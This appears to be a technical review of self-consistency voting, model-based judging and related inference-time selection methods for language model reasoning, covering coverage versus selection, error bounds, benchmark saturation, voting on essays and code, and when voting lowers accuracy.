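# Self-Consistency, Mutual Checking and Tree Search for Language Model Reasoning

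## What sampling and checking mean for a language model

Self-consistency, mutual checking and tree search are ways to get more accurate answers from a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, without training it further. They all use extra computation when the model answers. The model attempts the same problem several times, or in several directions, and a procedure then selects one answer. It may count votes among the attempts (self-consistency), use a model to judge them, or build a solution step by step, putting more effort into the branches that look promising (tree search). Researchers call this general approach inference-time or test-time scaling. Wang, Wang and Nie (2025), in *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies*, attribute the interest in it to a shortage of new high-quality training data, which had made it harder to improve models by making them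 larger.

Running a model again to sample more answers or check earlier ones often raises accuracy, even though the model gets no new facts about the problem and nobody tells it the answer between runs. Sometimes accuracy falls while the answers come to look more certain. To explain either outcome, we need to know where the information that separates right answers from wrong ones comes from.

### How a model writes an answer

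A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a whole common word and sometimes a fragment of a word or a few digits. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The program running the model converts these scores into probabilities, uses them to draw one token at random, and appends that token to the text. It repeats these steps with the longer text for each new token, so an answer of a thousand tokens takes a thousand draws.

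Temperature is a number in that formula. If token $i$ has score $z_i$ and the temperature is $T$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Take three candidate tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0. At $T = 1$ the top token has probability 0.67 and the bottom one 0.09. Halving the temperature moves these to 0.87 and 0.02, while doubling it gives 0.51 and 0.19. So a low temperature makes the model's favourite token more of a favourite, and a high one gives the others more of a chance. At temperature 0, by convention, the program always takes the highest-scoring token, and two runs on one question should then come out the same, small numerical effects aside. (Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, covers tokens, temperature and the alternative rules for drawing tokens at textbook length.)

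At any temperature above zero, two runs can diverge early. Each token depends on the text before it, so one different token in the first line of a solution can lead to a different method and a different result. Each complete attempt generated this way is called a sample.

A chain of thought is the series of written steps that a model produces before its final answer. In the standard example, which Wang and colleagues reproduce, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. A model shown a similar question with only a bare answer outputs 27. When the example solution includes its steps, the model generates 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct. Instructing the model to think step by step can have the same effect without an example. In early experiments, the gain was large mainly for models with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model),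 and it was small on easy questions.

Written steps can also be checked. Vals AI's *MATH 500*, a public leaderboard run by a company that tests models, reproduces a failed attempt at a trigonometry problem. The attempt correctly reduces the problem to 3 plus the sum of three squared cotangents and lists the squares as roughly 7.547, 1.420 and 0.031. It then gives their sum as 8 instead of 9, so its final answer is 11 instead of 12. A reader can find this mistake by redoing the addition, without already knowing the answer.

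A chain of thought is not a reliable record of how the model got its answer. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* that a chain can be fluent and internally consistent yet have no causal connection to the final answer. They also stress that later steps build on earlier ones, so an early error tends to persist even when the text that follows is coherent.

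A reasoning model is trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. In reinforcement learning, the model produces attempts, the attempts are scored, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. For reasoning models, the score often comes from comparing the final answer with a label, meaning a known correct answer, or from running tests on a program. Repeated sampling is therefore a way of training these models as well as a way of using them, and *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it the backbone of this kind of training. Answers can be checked against labels during training, but generally not when the model is in use.

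### Producing a right answer and picking it out

Suppose a model answers some question correctly with probability 0.2, independently on each attempt, and a user draws ten samples. All ten are wrong with probability $0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$. At least one is right with probability

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

That is a large improvement on 0.2 only for someone who has the label, since they can compare each sample with it and keep a match. Such a person has little need for the model. A user without the label sees ten answers, of which two are right on average, and can't tell which ones they are. If the user picks one at random, the chance of being right is 0.2, the same as with a single sample.

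There are therefore two problems, coverage and selection. Coverage is whether a correct answer appears anywhere among the samples. Across a benchmark, it is the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct, which papers often write as pass@k, for k samples. Selection is picking one answer from the set, and any rule that does this is a selector. In the example, a perfect selector scores 0.89, a random one scores 0.2, and one that systematically prefers wrong answers scores less than 0.2. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines the generation-verification gap as coverage minus the success rate of the selector in use.

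The 0.89 applies to a single problem and does not carry over to a benchmark on which the model averages 0.2. If the model solves each of half the problems with probability 0.4 and never solves the rest, the average is still 0.2, but ten samples give a coverage of only about 0.50. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) prove that, in general, the simple formula is an upper bound and real coverage falls below it whenever problems differ in difficulty.

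Coverage can be much higher than the accuracy of selection. In one experiment, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model from 2024, generated 256 samples for each of 500 competition mathematics problems at temperature 0.8. A single sample was right about 27% of the time, while coverage reached 88%. Returning the most frequent answer gave 45% accuracy, which had levelled off by about 64 samples. Voting therefore made less than a third of the gain over a single sample that a perfect selector would have made from the same samples.

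*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) had already reported the same pattern. In its mathematics experiments, coverage kept growing with the number of samples, but voting and trained scorers levelled off after roughly a hundred. The largest improvement from either method over the range studied was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

Those results come from old models and simple selectors, and the gap can be narrower. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, ran GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software, graded by hidden tests. A single attempt succeeded on 67.0% of tasks, and at least one of eight attempts succeeded on 79.0%. Their selector, which has no access to the hidden tests, uses models to discard doubtful candidates and compare the rest in pairs. It reached 76.4%, or 78% of the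 available gain.

### Where a selection signal can come from

Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove that more samples cannot solve the selection problem by themselves. Suppose exactly one of a hundred possible answers is bad, and a model proposes all hundred equally often no matter which one is bad. Ninety-nine per cent of its proposals are good, but its output is the same whichever answer is bad, so even a million samples alone give a selector no information about which answer to reject. Real models are rarely this uninformative, but the example shows that a selector needs either some sign of correctness in the samples or some evidence from outside them.

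Agreement among the samples is the easiest signal to compute, since it only requires counting answers. It works when correct samples give the same answer and wrong ones give many different answers. Another possible signal comes from showing the model an answer it has produced and asking whether it is correct (self-verification). This can catch a slip like the bad addition above. It is less clear why it would catch an error caused by a misconception, since the same misconception is still present when the model checks the answer.

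A second model's judgment is more useful if its misconceptions differ from the first model's. The two models may have learned from much the same text, so how much they differ has to be measured. A trained scorer, usually called a reward model, adds a different kind of information. It has learned from solutions that people or programs marked as good or bad, and those labels help it judge answers to new problems that are similar enough to the old ones. Some reward models, called process reward models, grade each step of a solution.

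An exact checker determines whether an output has the property it checks. A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules, and a test suite runs a program and checks its output. With a sound checker, a system can turn coverage directly into accuracy by drawing samples until one passes. Bay and Yearick point out that such checkers are the exception, and that many checks that seem exact are proxies; a wrong program, for example, can pass a finite set of tests.

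Repeated comparisons can make a weak judge reliable, provided it favors the right answer on the pair at hand. If a judge prefers the right answer over a wrong one with probability $1/2 + \sigma$, where $\sigma > 0$, the majority of $r$ independent comparisons is wrong with probability at most $e^{-2r\sigma^2}$, a standard bound that Sunkaraneni and colleagues use. For a judge that is right 60% of the time ($\sigma = 0.1$), the bound guarantees an error below 5% after 150 comparisons, and the actual error is about 1%. But if a judge is right on 60% of pairs overall and usually wrong about this one, more comparisons make the majority more likely to be wrong. Sunkaraneni and colleagues also find that a comparator with a misleading preference can lower accuracy.

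The most direct evidence that the judge's information matters comes from a variation that used a fixed set of software repairs sampled from Qwen3.6-27B. The only change was that the judge could see more of the surrounding code. Its edge $\sigma$ rose from 0.04 to 0.09, and the share of the available gain it recovered rose from 24% to 40%. Coverage was identical in both conditions, so the improvement came entirely from the extra code shown to the judge.

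A sophisticated selector is of little use to someone who can easily check an answer. Oversight of AI systems is difficult when people rely on a model for work they cannot check, such as a long proof or a security review of unfamiliar code, and the selector has to substitute for the check. Research on scalable oversight looks for ways to supervise such work, for instance by having models debate each other in front of a weaker judge. Repeated sampling is risky here because agreement can be mistaken for confirmation. Cai and colleagues make the statistical point that extra samples can reduce random variation without reducing a shared systematic error. A hundred samples may agree because the answer is right or because the model makes the same mistake every time, and a reader cannot tell which from the count alone.

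### The benchmarks

Researchers test these methods on benchmarks, fixed sets of problems with labels. Five of them come up repeatedly.

- GSM8K has about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps, with *SPOT* (2026) giving the size of the test portion as 1,319.
- MATH-500 is a random draw of 500 problems from MATH, a larger collection of high-school competition problems, as *Principled Thoughts for Latent Recursive LLM Systems* (2026) describes it.
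- AIME is an American invitational examination for strong high-school students, with two papers of 15 problems a year and a whole number from 0 to 999 as every answer.
- GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that expert validators answered correctly and most non-experts missed.
- StrategyQA asks yes/no questions whose intermediate steps the reader has to work out, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop; *LakeQA* (2026) explains that each one combines several facts that the question does not mention.

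The strongest models have largely solved GSM8K, MATH-500, AIME and GPQA Diamond. Skuse, in *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*, counts GSM8K as saturated from the point when GPT-4 scored 92%. On MATH, the best models scored about 5% at its release in 2021. The top score for MATH-500 at Vals AI was 96.40% in January 2026. Vals AI's *AIME* had a best score of 98.13% in April, and Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* one of 95.45% in September. The company has stopped running all three on new models. Artificial Analysis (2026), another independent tester, dropped GPQA Diamond from its index in September for the same reason. (The human baselines that *SOD* (2026) gives for GPQA Diamond, about 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts, sit oddly with the way its questions were chosen, and probably describe the wider question set.)

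It is harder to tell how difficult StrategyQA is for current models. In *Nudgeability* (2026), nine open-weight reasoning models with at most 32 billion parameters scored between 61.7% and 83.0% on it without outside help. But the experimenters picked tasks on which none of these models was near the maximum score, so the range is weak evidence of how the strongest systems would score.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the top models and the best score is close to the observed ceiling. By their index, 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks show high or very high saturation. This is a problem for safety work because evaluations help decide which systems need stronger safeguards. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) offers a partial remedy. A judge model that compared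 pairs of correct solutions could predict how well the models that wrote them would do on harder problems, with about a fifth of the error of a baseline that used only the saturated scores. Written solutions evidently contain information that final answers don't, but in this experiment the information was about the solver, and every answer was already known to be correct.

Small benchmarks also make scores noisier. One problem on a thirty-problem AIME set is worth more than three percentage points, so Vals AI ran each model eight times on each year's set and averaged the results.

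The form of the answer also matters, especially for voting. StrategyQA questions are yes-or-no, so all the wrong samples agree. If a model is right 20% of the time on a question, a large vote will nearly always pick the wrong answer. On an AIME problem, the wrong samples can be split among 999 other numbers, so a correct answer that appears in 20% of the samples can still be the most frequent one.

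## Voting over several sampled answers

Self-consistency, the simplest selector, returns the most frequent final answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues at Google introduced it in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) to replace greedy decoding, which generates a single chain of thought at temperature 0.

In their design, the prompt contains a few solved examples with the steps written out (eight of them for arithmetic), followed by the question. The model then produces $x$ samples at a temperature above zero. A short script pulls the final answer out of each one, for instance the first number after the words "The answer is". The chains themselves play no further part. If $a_i$ is the answer from sample $i$, the method returns

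$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{x} \mathbb{1}[a_i = a]$$

where the term inside the sum is 1 if sample $i$ gave the answer $a$, and 0 otherwise.

One of Wang and colleagues' test questions asks how far apart a cyclist's two stops are on a 60-mile trip, if the first is after 20 miles and the second is 15 miles before the end. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM-540B subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. One sampled chain subtracted both distances from 60 and got 25. Another placed the second stop at mile 45, subtracted 20, and also got 25. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that correct chains typically reach the same answer even when they take different routes, and that faulty chains are less likely to agree.

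The gains were large for the models of 2022. On GSM8K, PaLM-540B rose from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4% by voting over 40 samples, averaged over ten runs. A version of GPT-3 trained on code went from 60.1% to 78.0%. UL2, a much weaker model with 20 billion parameters, improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%. Five or ten samples usually gave most of the improvement. Weighting each vote by the model's own probability for the chain, adjusted for length, made no real difference (74.1% for PaLM).

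The gain from voting depends on how the samples vary. On LaMDA-137B, another Google model, Wang and colleagues voted over 40 greedy answers, each produced with the worked examples in a different order, and accuracy on GSM8K rose from 17.1% to 19.2%. Voting over 40 answers sampled at random from one prompt raised it to 27.7%. When the prompt called for equations instead of sentences, voting added only 1.5 points, which they attribute to the shorter chains leaving less room for variety.

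Voting also discards the reasoning chains, so a chain with factual errors counts as much as a sound one if both reach the same answer. For example, when asked whether Albany, Georgia, is the most populous Albany in the United States, PaLM produced one sampled chain that used slightly wrong population figures but still reached the correct answer (no).

### How a minority answer can win

For a fixed prompt and temperature, a model's probability of giving a particular answer is the total probability of all the reasoning chains that lead to it. Each sample is an independent draw from this distribution over answers, and the vote estimates its mode, the most probable answer. That answer does not need a majority. *CITE* (2026), a paper on when to stop sampling, notes that the leading answer can have less probability than "the aggregate mass of the long tail" and still be far ahead of every individual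 competitor.

Gui, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Which Answers Agree?*, give the example of a pool of 20 responses, 8 of them correct, from which 9 are drawn at random to vote. The vote is right 20.5% of the time if the 12 wrong responses all give the same answer, and 97.8% of the time if they give 12 different answers. The model's single-attempt accuracy is 40% in both cases, so we can't predict how well voting will do from a log that records only whether each response was correct.

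Li and Li (2026), in *From Discovery to Decision*, prove more generally that merging several wrong answers into one never helps the vote. The merged answer has at least as many votes as any of its parts had, while the right answer's count stays the same. In their example, each call gives the right answer with probability 0.3, a wrong one with probability 0.6, and nothing usable otherwise. A 16-call vote succeeds 7.4% of the time when there is only one possible wrong answer, and 88.7% of the time when the 0.6 probability is split equally among 32 wrong answers.

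They also made a real model less likely to repeat the same mistake across calls by rearranging the input independently for each call. On a word-sorting task with Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, this raised the vote's accuracy by 21.1 percentage points, even though accuracy on single calls hardly changed.

Wrong answers may not scatter this way on a given question. If many chains leave out the cyclist's last 15 miles, 40 becomes a strong candidate, even though every sample is drawn independently. Independence only means that one sample's random choices don't influence another's, so all the samples can still share a tendency to make the same mistake.

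### How many samples a vote needs

Feng, Alonso and Odonnat (2025), in *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models*, call a question aligned for a model if the right answer is the mode of its distribution, and misaligned otherwise. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities of the most likely and second most likely answers. For an aligned question, they show that the probability of the vote being wrong after $x$ samples is at most about

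$$e^{-xm}, \qquad m = \left(\sqrt{p_1} - \sqrt{p_2}\right)^2$$

They call $m$ the margin.

The square roots look odd, but a standard argument (a Chernoff bound) shows where they come from. Consider only the leader and one rival. Score each sample $+1$ for the leader, $-1$ for the rival and 0 for anything else. The rival ties or wins only if the total $S$ is zero or negative, and in that case $e^{-tS}$ is at least 1 for any positive $t$. The probability of this happening therefore can't exceed the average value of $e^{-tS}$, which for $x$ independent samples is

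$$\left(p_1 e^{-t} + p_2 e^{t} + 1 - p_1 - p_2\right)^x$$

The bracket is smallest when $e^t = \sqrt{p_1/p_2}$, where it equals $1 - m$. We also have $(1-m)^x \le e^{-xm}$.

Suppose a model gives the right answer 50% of the time and its most common wrong answer 30% of the time. The margin is about 0.025, and $e^{-xm}$ falls below 5% at about 118 samples. If a second model gives the right answer 40% of the time and its most common wrong answer 10% of the time, the margin is 0.1 and about 30 samples are enough. The second model needs about a quarter as many samples, even though it is right less often on a single attempt.

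These figures account for only one wrong answer. Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, state a version that multiplies the bound by the number of possible wrong answers, since any of them could win the vote. By their formula, the first example needs 144 samples if the remaining 20% all goes to a third answer, and the second needs 46 if six wrong answers have 10% each. Feng and colleagues include this factor in a correction term that shrinks as $x$ grows, and they group the rare answers together so that the bound stays useful even when a question has endless possible answers.

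Even the simplified figures are pessimistic. In the first example, the vote's actual error under a normal approximation is below 1% after 118 samples, and roughly 50 samples would bring it to 5%.

An earlier bound, from *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025), depends only on the gap $p_1 - p_2$ and requires 150 samples whenever the gap is 0.2. But a lead of 25% over 5% is easier to detect than one of 50% over 30%, because a rare rival answer seldom appears often enough by chance to win the vote. The margin accounts for this difference. It is about 0.076 for the first pair, so 40 samples suffice under the simplified bound.

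Feng and colleagues checked the bound on small and mid-sized open models by collecting 100 answers to each question and simulating votes from them. The error fell at a rate that correlated closely with the margin and was typically 1.2 to 1.5 times the rate predicted from the margin alone. Drawing the simulated votes from recorded answers guaranteed that they were independent, so the experiment mostly tests how loose the bound is.

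On a misaligned question, the same mathematics makes the vote converge on a wrong answer. Feng and colleagues conclude that the model is inherently incapable of answering such a question, which seems too strong. A model that reaches the right answer in 30% of its samples can produce it, and a selector that uses other information might still pick it out.

### Why progress on a benchmark is slower

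Even when the error on each aligned question falls exponentially, the average error over a benchmark falls much more slowly, because margins vary between questions and those with the smallest margins eventually account for most of the remaining error.

After $x$ samples, the vote has mostly settled the questions whose margin is well above $1/x$. It has hardly begun to settle those well below. The remaining error is therefore roughly proportional to the share of questions with a margin under $1/x$. Feng and colleagues write the average as

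$$\text{error}(x) = \int_0^1 e^{-mx}\, p(m)\, dm$$

where $p(m)$ is the density of margins across the dataset, and they show that if this density grows like $1/\sqrt{m}$ near zero, the error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{x}$. That is a power law. Four times as many samples halve the remaining error, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many.

A density of this shape can arise naturally. The margin is the square of the difference $\sqrt{p_1} - \sqrt{p_2}$. If that difference is spread fairly evenly near zero across questions, the share of questions with a margin below a small $\epsilon$ is proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, which corresponds to a $1/\sqrt{m}$ density. The decay would follow a faster power law in a dataset with unusually few small margins, and would be exponential again if no margins fell below some fixed value.

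As more samples are added, the vote converges to the model's most likely answer, whether or not it is correct. Misaligned questions, where that answer is wrong, therefore set a minimum error rate on the full benchmark. Li and Long took nine samples per MATH-500 problem from GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and a wrong answer got more votes than the right one on 28.4% of problems.

Feng and colleagues found steady power-law curves with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K, which has free-response questions. The curves often rose and fell with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on GPQA Diamond, which is multiple-choice. Feng and colleagues suspect that multiple choice concentrates wrong votes on a few options, making more questions misaligned, which fits Gui and colleagues' example. A smooth curve on one kind of benchmark is therefore a poor guide to the curve on the other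 kind.

### What extra samples leave unchanged

Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, separate the part of the error that sampling can reduce from the part that it can't. They treat an answer's share of the votes as a statement of confidence in it. An ideal share would be 1 for the right answer and 0 for every other. If the model gives some answer with probability $p$, the expected squared distance between its share in $x$ samples and that ideal is

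$$\frac{p(1-p)}{x} + (p - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Zhou and colleagues call the first term estimation error and the second model error.

Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability 0.4. The estimation error is 0.024 with 10 samples and 0.0024 with 100, while the model error is 0.36 in both cases. The additional 90 samples make the estimate of that probability more precise but do not raise the probability itself.

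The decomposition concerns confidence, but a vote depends only on how the answers rank. If the right answer has a 40% share, the model error is 0.36 whether its best rival has 10% or 50%, yet the right answer will win nearly every large vote in the first case and lose nearly every one in the second. Ranking two shares correctly is also much easier than measuring either precisely, which is why estimation error falls only as $1/x$ while the chance of a wrong winner on an aligned question falls exponentially.

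Zhou and colleagues propose adding up the model's probabilities for the distinct chains behind each answer, rather than counting votes. This reduces the estimation error faster but does not change the model error. Reducing model error requires a better model or a confidence measure based on something other than answer frequency.

### Essays and other text

A script can tally the votes when answers are numbers or multiple-choice letters. Two good summaries of a report are almost never identical, so each sampled summary would get one vote.

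Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, put all the responses into one prompt and asked the model to select the most consistent. On questions where answers can be counted, this was about as accurate as choosing the most common answer. With eight samples from PaLM 2-L on GSM8K, the model's selections scored 90.2% and counting scored 90.4%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the method raised the share of free-form answers that a trained model rated truthful from 62.1% to 67.7%.

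The method does not count answers exactly. GSM8K accuracy dropped when the prompt contained 16 responses instead of eight, which Chen and colleagues attributed to long prompts and imperfect counting. Oh and Lee (2025), in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, compared exact counting with asking the model to choose, using six short-answer benchmarks and ten samples per question. For Llama 3.1 8B, counting averaged 72.2% and asking the model averaged 67.7%. For the larger Llama 3.3 70B, the difference was only 0.2 points, so part of the problem is probably that the smaller model is a weak judge.

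When a model compares sampled answers to choose one, long responses may not all fit in its context window. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) uses a version of this method as a baseline. This baseline cuts every sample to a fixed length before the comparison, so the model can't see differences that appear after the cut. If the model's reply contains no usable number identifying its choice, the baseline returns the first sample.

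It is also unclear how much the model's choice depends on agreement among the responses. Oh and Lee observe that it sometimes selects a more accurate response that disagrees with the majority. In Chen and colleagues' summarization tests, asking for the most detailed response produced summaries closer to the reference than asking for the most consistent one. In those cases the model is judging quality rather than just counting agreement, so it will make the same kinds of errors as a model used as a judge.

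Oh and Lee's alternative turns each response into a vector and selects the response most similar to the others. They train a few extra token representations for this purpose without changing the model. The method does as well as counting on short answers, with at most 0.9% extra running time, and on long answers it is usually slightly better than asking the model to choose. However, similarity in meaning is a looser standard than equality, because two essays can be alike in almost everything but differ in the most important claim.

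Picking a whole response also discards anything useful in the others. Thirukovalluru, Huang and Dhingra (2024), in *Atomic Self-Consistency for Better Long Form Generations*, therefore vote on individual sentences. They draw 50 responses, split them into sentences, and group sentences with similar meanings. They drop the small groups, take the longest sentence from each remaining group, and have the model merge these into a new answer.

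With ChatGPT on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions that need several answers each, the merged text contained 44.1% of the reference answers, compared with 37.1% for a single response. The merged text was also nearly twice as long, which tends to raise this score. A stricter measure, which uses a separate question-answering model, improved by about three points. Merging removes true facts that appear in only a few responses and keeps false ones that appear in many. Sentences taken from different responses also may not form a coherent argument, so the method suits lists of facts better than proofs.

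Thirukovalluru and colleagues also replaced the group-size filter with a check of each fact against retrieved Wikipedia passages. The share of reference answers barely changed, at 45.0%. On this task, filtering by frequency worked almost as well as filtering by outside evidence, at least by a measure that mostly counts what the answer includes.

### Programs

Programs are as hard to compare by eye as essays, but a computer can run them. No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave identically on every input. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) describes the usual approximation, which is to run all the sampled programs on a finite set of test inputs and group the programs that produce identical outputs. A selector then returns a program from the largest group. This method needs test inputs but not the correct outputs, so nobody has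 to solve the problem first. The system in *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) returns nothing if the largest group falls below a set share of the samples.

Grouping programs only when their outputs match on every input can split the vote badly. Suppose there are three special cases, and one program handles them all correctly while three others each get a different one wrong. Exact matching produces four groups of one. If we count agreements on each case separately, the correct program matches each of the others on two cases and scores six, while each faulty program scores four. *Divide-and-Conquer Meets Consensus* (2024) uses this kind of reasoning to argue that counting partial agreement can find a correct program even when it is in the minority.

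*Majority Voting for Code Generation* (Launer, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) tested soft matching on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. Single attempts by a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model succeeded 30.8% of the time. Selecting among 64 programs by input-by-input agreement raised this to 41.2%. Coverage was 48.9%, so selection achieved more than half of the available gain. However, the researchers used the benchmark's own test inputs, which are probably better than anything an ordinary user would have.

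When programs are compared by running them, the choice of inputs matters more than the voting rule. *Semantic Voting* (Jiang, Yi and Zhu, 2026) compared several ways of selecting programs written by Google's Gemini 3 and 3.1 models. Three rules that used all of the execution results gave almost the same accuracy when applied to the same inputs. Accuracy rose by as much as 11.3 points, under the same rule, when the few examples in the problem statement were replaced with inputs that a model had designed to cover different cases. If no input tests an edge case, a program that fails only there produces the same outputs as a correct one, so voting can't distinguish them.

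In their experiments, selectors that used all of the execution results beat an all-or-nothing vote by 19 to 52 points. That margin may be misleading, because the vote discarded any program that crashed on even one generated input, including inputs outside the problem's intended range. Compared with simply taking the first program that parses, the best of the three rules ranged from 1.4 points worse to 0.6 points better on MBPP+, a set of basic Python tasks on which these models already score above 90%.

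Running the code shows what each program does, and a vote over essays has no comparable evidence. But agreement among the samples is still the only evidence of what the program should do, and Launer and colleagues report substantial agreement on incorrect programs as well.

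## When voting makes answers worse

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question in 35% of its samples and one particular wrong answer in 45%. The remaining 20% are stray answers that hardly ever repeat, so they rarely win a vote. A vote over five samples is therefore right about 39% of the time, slightly more often than a single sample. But as the number of samples grows further, the common wrong answer wins more often. A vote over 100 samples is right about 13% of the time, and a vote over 1,000 about 0.02% of the time. Feng and colleagues call this kind of question misaligned.

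### How the average can rise while most problems get worse

A vote over very many samples almost always returns the model's most common answer, so it gets each problem either almost always right or almost always wrong. For example, if samples are right 10% of the time on six multiple-choice problems and 60% of the time on four others, single samples average 30%. A large vote fails on the six and succeeds on the four, which raises the average to 40% even though accuracy falls on most of the problems.

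In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) tested voting on GPQA Diamond with two small models from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Each model answered all 198 questions at least 64 times. Compared with a single sample, a 64-sample vote lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose, from 0.342 to 0.369 for Qwen and from 0.273 to 0.313 for Llama. Bahuguna had predicted that voting would lower accuracy on at least a third of 151 questions set aside for the test. It did so on 60.3% for Qwen and 65.6% for Llama.

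The harm rate makes voting look worse than it is, because it counts any loss of accuracy on a problem, however small. A fall from 2% to zero counts as much as a fall from 45% to zero. Nearly every problem whose most common answer is wrong therefore counts as harmed, as long as the model occasionally gives the right answer. The 64-sample votes were wrong on about 63% of the problems for Qwen and 69% for Llama, so the harm rates mostly reflect how hard the questions were for these models. Llama's single samples were barely more accurate than random guessing, which would score 25%.

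Voting can also raise accuracy on a problem by more than it can lower it. If a wrong answer is the most common one, the right answer has less than half of the samples, so voting can lower accuracy by at most 50 percentage points. If the right answer leads on a four-option question with barely more than a quarter of the samples, voting can raise accuracy by almost 75 points. The largest losses Bahuguna measured were 47 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama, while a few problems gained as much as 66 or 70.

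On average, voting helped a little here, and the average is the right measure for someone who runs a model on thousands of questions and cares about the total score. The harm rate matters more to someone who treats a growing majority as growing evidence, because for these two models the growing majority favored the wrong answer on most of the questions.

### Why accuracy can rise and then fall

A mixture of easy and hard problems can also make average accuracy rise and then fall as the vote gets larger. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, observed this with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. They used AVeriTeC, a set of 500 factual claims that a model sorts into four verdicts, and varied the number of samples per claim from 2 to 1,000. On one claim, GPT-3.5 gave the right verdict in 34% of samples and the same wrong verdict in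 56%.

Their explanation is easiest to follow with only two possible answers. Suppose half the questions are easy, with a sample right 85% of the time, and half are hard, with a sample right 40% of the time. Voting then gives these accuracies:

| Samples | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | Very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 0.850 | 0.939 | 0.973 | 0.988 | 1 |
| Hard questions | 0.400 | 0.352 | 0.317 | 0.290 | 0 |
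| Average | 0.625 | 0.646 | 0.645 | 0.639 | 0.5 |

The vote settles much sooner on the easy questions than on the hard ones because their margin is 0.286, compared with 0.020 for the hard ones. The average therefore includes most of the possible gain after three samples, but most of the possible loss appears only as more samples are added, and voting eventually does worse than a single sample.

In this two-level model, the curve eventually falls whenever the hard questions' success rate is closer to 50% than the easy questions' rate is. Whether it rises first depends on the mix of questions. With the probabilities above, it does if more than about 35% are easy. (Chen and colleagues' theorem has this inequality reversed, but the recurrence in their proof gives the version here.) The curve can also fall first and then rise. If half the questions are easy, with a success rate of 65%, and half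 are hard, with a rate of 10%, average accuracy falls from 0.375 with one sample to 0.373 with three, then rises to 0.387 with five.

A mix of easy and hard questions does not guarantee a visible peak in accuracy. GPQA Diamond is strongly mixed for Bahuguna's two models, with dozens of questions that each model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. But Qwen's average on the 151 test problems stayed within about half a percentage point across all vote sizes.

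Chen and colleagues propose fitting a curve of accuracy against the number of samples on a small set of questions, then using the number at which the curve peaks. This can work if later questions resemble the fitted ones, but the fitted questions need labels, because the user can't work out from the samples alone how often the majority is wrong on this kind of question.

### Reasoning models repeat their mistakes more often

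A wrong answer wins votes only if the model's errors repeat. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, examined whether long reasoning makes errors more repetitive. The Qwen3 models are well suited to testing this because a setting in the prompt switches their reasoning mode on or off without changing the model's parameters. Comparing a reasoning model with a separate ordinary one can't settle the question, since the two usually differ in training and often in size.

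Althoubi tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in both modes, plus four other models for comparison. Each configuration answered each of 1,171 problems from five benchmarks eight times, for a total of 74,944 samples, half of them from the Qwen3 models.

The main measure is a collision index, the probability that two wrong samples picked at random from the same problem give the same answer. If $n$ samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the wrong answer $a$, the index is

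$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Suppose two of eight samples are right. Of the six wrong ones, four give 12, one gives 7 and one gives 20. The index is $(4 \times 3)/(6 \times 5) = 0.4$, and 12 wins the vote by four to two. If the six wrong samples had all given different answers, the index would be 0 and the right answer would win by two votes to one.

With reasoning on, the index was higher in all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five benchmarks), with a median increase of 0.133. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.379 to 0.509 on MATH-500 and from 0.650 to 0.771 on GPQA Diamond.

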